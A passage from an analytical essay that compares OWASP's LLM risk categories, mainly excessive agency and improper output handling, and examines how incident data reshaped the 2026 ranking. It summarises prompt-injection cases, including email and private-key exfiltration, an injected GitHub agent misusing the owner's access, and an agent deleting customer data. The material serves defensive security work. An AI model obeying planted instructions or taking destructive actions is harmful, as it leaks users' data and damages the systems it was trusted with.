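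The call to fetch the email in Rehberger's theft could satisfy the controls on both user context and approval, because Zapier already had the user's permission and many developers would not treat reading as a high-impact action. A developer could still prevent the theft by removing the browsing tool or blocking requests to unknown hosts. OWASP had already dropped taint tracing by version 1.1, and in the 2025 edition it also dropped the description of the fault.

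OpenAI retired ChatGPT plugins in spring 2024, which may have made an entry about "plugins" look out of date and contributed to its removal. OWASP did not give this as a reason in its announcement or its introduction.

### Does "insufficient scrutiny" separate the two entries?

OWASP distinguishes excessive agency from output handling in one sentence, which describes output handling as "concerned with insufficient scrutiny of LLM outputs". Taken literally, this description does not separate the two, because a tool call is also model output, and an application that scrutinized every call closely enough would catch any damaging action.

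During the drafting, Wilson offered an analogy that OWASP (2024) published in its November newsletter. He associated excessive agency with deliberate design decisions, such as letting HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, manage a spaceship's life support. He put tricking a model into generating "sneaky code" more under output handling. This distinction is easier to apply than OWASP's sentence, but it has exceptions. Passing a model's code to `exec` is also a design decision, and a correct answer can contain a live script even if no one tricked the model.

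A more useful test is how the developer would fix the fault. It belongs under output handling if the fix is to check or encode the model's text before another program uses it, and under excessive agency if the fix is to limit what the application can do, even when the text is well formed.

| Case | Where OWASP puts it | Output-handling repair | Agency repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model-written command deletes tables | Output handling | Accept only permitted `SELECT` statements | Use a read-only database account |
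| A customer gets 100 years' fees refunded | Excessive agency | Check the amount in each call | Enforce a monthly limit in the payment service |
| A Slack AI link carries a private key | Excessive agency, as a reference | Remove links to outside hosts | Keep public messages out of prompts that contain private ones |

The example of the deleted tables fits both the output handling and excessive agency entries. OWASP attributes the deletion to a lack of scrutiny, but if the chat feature only answers questions, its database account also has more permissions than it needs. If administrators use the feature to delete tables, the account needs that permission, and the developer has to check each command or ask for approval.

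The refund belongs under excessive agency. The model produces a valid call with a valid number, so encoding the output would change nothing, and a check on each call would miss a series of small refunds.

The Slack AI case fits output handling better, because the key leaked through a link the model had written. OWASP does not explain why it cites the case under excessive agency. Its entry on output handling describes a scenario closer to the Slack case, in which a summarising tool sends sensitive content to an attacker's server because nothing filters the output.

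There is some case for calling this excessive agency too, since Slack AI used a message from a public channel the user had never joined. But a rule against combining public and private messages would make the assistant less useful, and removing the link would stop this theft with less loss of usefulness.

### When one failure fits two entries

If a bug fits two entries, two reviewers may classify it differently, and a company that counts bugs by entry will get unreliable totals. The entries overlap so much that in version 1.1, OWASP cited Rehberger's post on the email theft under prompt injection, output handling, plugin design and excessive agency.

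Wilson wrote that the overlap had never bothered him. He wanted the list to make people think about the risks and did not regard it as a "mutually exclusive taxonomy". This is reasonable for an awareness document, but it doesn't help someone who needs to count incidents.

A stronger reply is that the entries lead developers to different fixes, and an application may need more than one. Kroll, a risk consultancy, describes a chatbot that lets users invite others by email. The chatbot passes the addresses to a backend API that can also delete users and change their roles. If an attacker gets the model to request a deletion, an output check could reject the request because the application expects only an email address. The developer could also give the chatbot credentials that only allow invitations, so the API would refuse the deletion even if the output check had a bug. But the credentials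 wouldn't stop a browser from running a script that the model put in the invitation.

A developer who picked only one entry for this chatbot would probably make only one of these repairs. The overlap is therefore useful when reviewers use the list as a set of questions, though it makes classification less consistent.

Harang praised the entry on output handling but saw some confusion with least-privilege issues. He suggested renaming excessive agency "Failure to Implement Least Privilege". That name would distinguish the two entries more clearly on permissions and functions, but it would cover autonomy less well, because an assistant with exactly the access it needs can still act without asking.

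### Old names left in the new text

The 2025 edition still contains names that the list no longer uses. In the entry on improper output handling, OWASP contrasts the risk with "Overreliance", which the list has replaced with Misinformation. The sentence that distinguishes excessive agency from output handling still refers to "Insecure Output Handling". The word "plugin" also remains in two examples of excessive agency and in the mailbox scenario.

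Most of these leftovers only make the list harder to search, but "Overreliance" also makes the meaning slightly unclear. Manjesh S. points out that the new entry focuses on models producing false information, and the old one on people trusting it too much. OWASP therefore distinguishes output handling from a risk that no longer has its own entry.

Haste may explain some of this. The project had planned to publish on 1 October, but the organisers were still collecting revised entries in late September and said the work was slightly behind schedule.

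## How votes and incident records changed the 2026 ranking

For the 2026 edition, OWASP checked its members' judgement against records of real failures for the first time. A vote by hundreds of practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking, and the records counted for a quarter. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, while improper output handling fell from fifth to last.

Wilson told ReversingLabs that the risks had been purely theoretical when the list began, and that this was the first time the project had enough data to affect its decisions.

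### What the 7,714 records contain

The project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers to sort the records into categories, and 6,639 had enough detail to be sorted. The other 1,075, about 14%, did not count towards the ranking.

Vulnerability databases list flaws in software, whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak has an entry, although Microsoft reported no attacks. Harm databases list events, such as the deletion of Replit's customer data, which need not involve a flaw in any published software. The combined total therefore doesn't measure how often LLM applications cause damage. The choice of databases probably also affects the ranking, because a chatbot's false answer can appear in a harm database but will rarely get an entry in a vulnerability database.

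ReversingLabs and Invicti both report the totals and the weights, but neither gives the classifiers' error rates or says how many incidents were filed under excessive agency or output handling. If the classifiers were right 90% of the time, they would misfile about 664 records, which is as many as each entry would have if the records were spread evenly across all ten. Consistent mistakes would distort the counts more than random ones, which would partly cancel out.

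Consistent mistakes are likely because the entries overlap. A classifier that had to choose one category for EchoLeak could reasonably pick prompt injection, output handling or sensitive information disclosure. If it tended to classify incidents by their outcome, which for EchoLeak is the disclosure of private data, it would undercount prompt injection and output handling.

Counting incidents also ignores how serious they are. If OWASP gave every record the same weight, a chatbot's wrong answer counted as much as a flaw that lets a stranger run code on a server. Output handling could rank much lower as a result, since the flaws that Ma and colleagues collected were often critical.

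### Ranks or scores

The project leaders told ReversingLabs that they limited the incident data to a quarter of the weight because the list is a consensus product, and with more weight, one noisy year of data could override practitioners' judgement. They said a quarter was enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the data were far apart.

Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but according to Infosecurity Magazine, it would not have made the top ten on raw incidents alone. Taken literally, this means at least ten categories ranked above it by incidents. The list has only nine other entries, so OWASP must have sorted the records into at least one category that it left off the list.

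The simplest way to combine the two rankings would be to average them:

```
score = 0.75 × rank in the vote + 0.25 × rank by incidents
```

A weighted average of ranks, with 75% for the vote and 25% for incidents, does not produce the published list. Under that method, the entry with the lowest score would rank first. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh or lower on incidents, so its score would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure finished second, and Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on it. If it was second on both, its score would be 2, and it would have taken first place. Even if it was third on both, its score would be 3, which is still lower than prompt injection's.

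OWASP may have combined scores instead. Ranks show the order of the entries but not the distance between them, and prompt injection may have won the vote by a wide margin. These invented scores out of 100 show how it could have stayed first:

| | Vote score | Incident score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 | 10 | 77.5 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 70 | 90 | 75 |

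Here the entry with the highest score ranks first. The vote makes up three-quarters of the score and incidents make up a quarter, so an entry that leads another in the vote stays ahead if that lead is more than a third of the gap by which it trails on incidents. In the example, prompt injection leads by 30 points in the vote and trails by 80 on incidents, so it narrowly ranks first.

The leaders may instead have made an exception. Invicti describes an argument about defences, explained below, as the main reason prompt injection stayed first. If the calculation had already ranked it first, the leaders would have needed that argument only to explain the low incident count, not to justify the rank.

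OWASP seems more likely to have used scores than ranks. ReversingLabs reports that the balance between vote and data determined every final rank, which rules out an exception. Invicti also says that misinformation had the widest gap between vote and data. That could be right if OWASP measured the gap in scores. It cannot be right in ranks if the vote covered only the ten entries, because a move from tenth to first is nine places and prompt injection's gap was at least ten.

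### The "defense effect"

In the 2026 edition, OWASP attributes prompt injection's low count to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If so, the count understates a risk that companies are spending money to contain. Advait Patel, a security engineer who created another OWASP project, made the same argument to ReversingLabs.

*aiAuthZ* provides some support for this, since the current models it tested resisted every standard attack. A company that stopped defending its application because it had seen no incidents could easily start seeing them.

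However, the count could also be low because prompt injection is rarer or less harmful than practitioners think, or because classifiers filed injected prompts under the data leaks they caused. To tell these explanations apart, OWASP would need to compare well-defended applications with poorly defended ones, or count attempted attacks as well as successful ones. If attackers often succeeded against the poorly defended applications, it would be much more convincing that defences keep the count low.

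The argument is harder to accept because Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, better models cannot explain the low count. Controls outside the model might, but their benefit would show up in the records of what attackers managed to do, which fall under other entries.

OWASP also treats disagreements between the vote and the data differently depending on their direction. The leaders concluded that voters had underrated misinformation, which had more incidents than voters expected, but that the records understated the risk of prompt injection, which had fewer. Both conclusions could be correct, but the second needs evidence about defences. Without it, the same argument could justify a high rank for any popular entry with few recorded incidents.

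Insecure output handling may be among the entries whose risk the incident records understate most, if successful defences keep incidents out of those records. Developers have been defending against it for decades by encoding text for browsers, and many web frameworks now do this automatically.

### All ten moves

| Entry in the 2026 edition | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | None |
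| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | None |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Up 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Down 1 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Down 1 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | Up 4 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Up 2 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 | Down 1 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Down 1 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | Down 5 |

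Unbounded consumption rose four places and excessive agency rose three, although Invicti calls excessive agency's rise the biggest on the list. Unbounded consumption covers applications that let people use a model without adequate limits, which can interrupt the service or produce an enormous bill. OWASP used to present it mainly as denial of service, but now emphasises that an attacker can trigger expensive computation while spending almost nothing.

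Agents are part of the reason for this rise too. Eilon Cohen of the security company Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations, especially if the agent keeps retrying a failed step. Even without an attacker, the issue-tracker assistant could get stuck in a loop overnight and use up the company's budget by morning. Cohen recommends limiting steps and tool calls, which also restricts an agent's autonomy.

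According to Superblocks's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, incident data raised unbounded consumption and misinformation above where the vote alone would have put them. Voters had ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident records.

Misinformation now overlaps with excessive agency. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a vulnerability and files a critical ticket, which an engineer then spends three hours investigating. Suppose the assistant instead wrongly concludes that a real issue has been fixed, and closes it. This case fits misinformation because the action follows from a false statement, but it also fits excessive agency, which covers damaging actions that follow from any kind of bad output. A team that files it under misinformation will probably make the assistant verify its conclusions, while a team that files it under excessive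 agency will probably require approval before the assistant can close issues.

### Why excessive agency rose

OWASP attributes the rise to agents, because the damage is happening in agent deployments. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, which makes password and access management software, told ReversingLabs that most early LLM applications were chat interfaces or used a single tool. By 2026, London said, agents with memory, file access and permission to call other services had become normal.

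The entry's text changed less than its rank. In *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術 (NTT Data Intellilink) finds little new material in the entry and concludes that known risks have begun to appear in practice. OWASP put much of its new material on agents into the prompt injection entry. In one example there, an attacker plants text in an issue tracker or support ticket to make a user's model act with that user's access, which is greater than the attacker's. The example cites the GitHub attack that Invariant Labs found.

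Michael Bargury of Zenity, which sells security software for agents, said in a statement released by OWASP that the vote and the incident records agreed most clearly on excessive agency. Invicti says the same, but also calls sensitive information disclosure the only entry on which the vote and the records agreed fully. Invicti's two claims are compatible if the first compares only the entries that changed rank.

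If voters and incident records both put excessive agency near third place, the vote alone would have raised it about as far, and the records only confirmed the rise. By contrast, voters left misinformation near the bottom, and the records raised it.

The two rankings are not fully independent. Practitioners had read about Replit's agent and similar cases before they voted, and the database of harms may also include such cases. A few well-publicised incidents could therefore have raised excessive agency in both rankings.

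The classifiers may also have been unable to recognise *excessive* agency. That depends on the agent's task, and short incident reports often describe what an agent did but not its task or permissions. A classifier would probably file any harmful action by an agent under excessive agency. For example, an agent that pays a false invoice may have had only the access its job required. If many records are like this, the count shows that agents cause damage, but not how often removing surplus tools or permissions would have prevented it.

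Some of the people explaining the rank also have a commercial interest in it. Constantin (2026) notes in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* that Wilson, who co-led the list, is also chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam. Wilson argues in a column that the hardest problems now lie outside the model. His argument is a good reason to take excessive agency seriously, but it applies equally to output handling, which also depends on code outside the model and ranked last.

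### Why output handling fell

OWASP widened the output handling entry to include terminals and renderers that fetch URLs automatically. The entry fell in the ranking even though the wider definition should include more incidents.

Invicti and Patel both say that the risk from output handling did not shrink. Patel writes that it fell in the ranking because "everything above it got more urgent". This explains part of the fall. The growth of agents is a good reason for excessive agency, unbounded consumption and misinformation to overtake it, and the incident data also helped raise the last two.

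But every entry that ranked below output handling in 2025 now ranks above it, including two that dropped a place. One of them is vector and embedding weaknesses, which concerns the search systems that find documents for a model to read. Invicti reports that the entry's scope did not change. It is not obvious why these weaknesses became more urgent than output handling in two years, so practitioners probably also became less worried about output handling.

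The incident data is unlikely to have caused most of the fall, because the vote has three times as much influence on the ranking. If OWASP had averaged ranks with that weighting, an entry's incident rank would have had to be 20 places worse than its vote rank to lower its average by five places. OWASP combined scores instead, so entries with similar scores can change places more easily. Even so, voters had probably moved output handling well below fifth before OWASP added the incident records.

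They may have thought that unsafe output handling had become rarer, but other data gives little support for this. Code injection was the most frequent weakness in the advisories that *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* examined. Some of those cases may not have involved a model's output, but code injection would be unlikely to rank first if the risk had nearly disappeared.

Better defences are a more plausible explanation for part of the fall. Voters may reasonably rank a problem with known repairs, such as encoding and parameterized queries, below one without, such as prompt injection. But developers do not always apply known repairs. Copilot's enterprise search page had the SearchLeak flaw a year after EchoLeak, although its developers knew that HTML in an answer had to be neutralized.

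Some cases may also be missing because people record them as ordinary web flaws. If a customer-service page runs a script from a chatbot's answer, whoever reports the flaw may call it cross-site scripting and never mention a language model. A search for LLM incidents would then miss it. Even well-known cases such as EchoLeak get inconsistent labels.

Other cases may have moved to excessive agency. In 2023, an application that let a model delete records often ran SQL that the model had written. Today the model is more likely to call a tool such as `delete_record`. Both applications act on output they should have checked, but a reviewer would probably file the old one under output handling and the new one under excessive agency. As developers replace free text with tool calls, the count for output handling can fall without any application becoming safer.

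OWASP's diagram of the ten risks suggests another source of undercounting. It has three rings, with ways into a system on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and final impacts at the centre. Excessive agency and output handling are both amplifiers, which turn a successful injection into stolen data or a harmful action. An incident report may well include the way in and the final damage but leave out the amplifier. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because excessive agency is in the same ring and came third.

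Insecure output handling most likely fell in the ranking because of growing concern about agents, confidence in established defences, and inconsistent labels that made it look rarer than it is. Without the counts, it isn't possible to say how much each factor contributed.

### The model as a component and as an actor

The 2026 edition covers the model as a component of an application and leaves the model as an actor to the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published on 9 December 2025. According to Invicti, a model counts as an actor when it can call tools, keep memory between sessions, and trigger consequences in other systems.

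In the issue tracker, a model that summarises issue 2 when an employee clicks a button is a component, because the application decides what happens before and after. It would be an actor if it worked through new bug reports overnight, assigning them to engineers, closing duplicates and remembering earlier reports.

Many applications fall between these two. An assistant may have a single tool and no memory, or it may ask for approval before every change. Respan notes that many real incidents are on the boundary. The entries for unbounded consumption and excessive agency therefore refer readers to the agentic list.

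Utter (2026), in *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s*, assigns the LLM list to the model layer and the agentic list to the execution layer. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* contrasts model behaviour with autonomous behaviour, and counts output handling as model behaviour. Neither description suits output handling, because the fault is in the code that uses the model's answer. "Component" and "actor" are better terms because a component can be unsafe to use without misbehaving.

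### The closest entries in the agentic list

The agentic list has no entry called excessive agency or improper output handling. It divides most of the same ground between entries on tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, and unexpected code execution. OWASP's 2026 edition includes an appendix that maps its risks to nine outside frameworks, one of which is the agentic list. For the faults described earlier, the closest matches in substance are:

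| Fault | Entry in the LLM list | Closest entry in the agentic list |
|---|---|---|
| A summarising assistant can delete issues | Excessive agency | Tool misuse |
| A tool reads one user's files through an account that can open everyone's | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| An agent changes production data without approval | Excessive agency | Tool misuse |
| An application runs a model-written shell command | Improper output handling | Unexpected code execution |
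| An application runs a model-written SQL statement | Improper output handling | Tool misuse or unexpected code execution |
| A chat page runs a script or loads an image from an answer | Improper output handling | No close match |

Excessive agency is a fault in how a developer set up the application, whereas tool misuse is something an agent does, and it can involve a tool the agent needs. For example, an agent that pays invoices needs a payment function, so it can misuse that function by paying a false invoice even if it has no unnecessary functions.

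Identity and privilege abuse matches the confused deputy more closely. The GitHub attack fits this entry because text in a public repository made the agent use the owner's access to private ones. It also fits tool misuse, since the agent called ordinary GitHub functions. The agentic list therefore has overlapping entries, as the LLM list does, and a company that adds up incidents from both will count some twice.

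Output handling closely matches unexpected code execution when an agent writes and runs a program. Other parts of output handling have no obvious place in the agentic list. Even if an agent chooses and uses its tools correctly, its log page can run a script from its output, and a terminal can execute an escape sequence in a tool's result. A team that builds an agent and reads only the agentic list could easily miss both problems.
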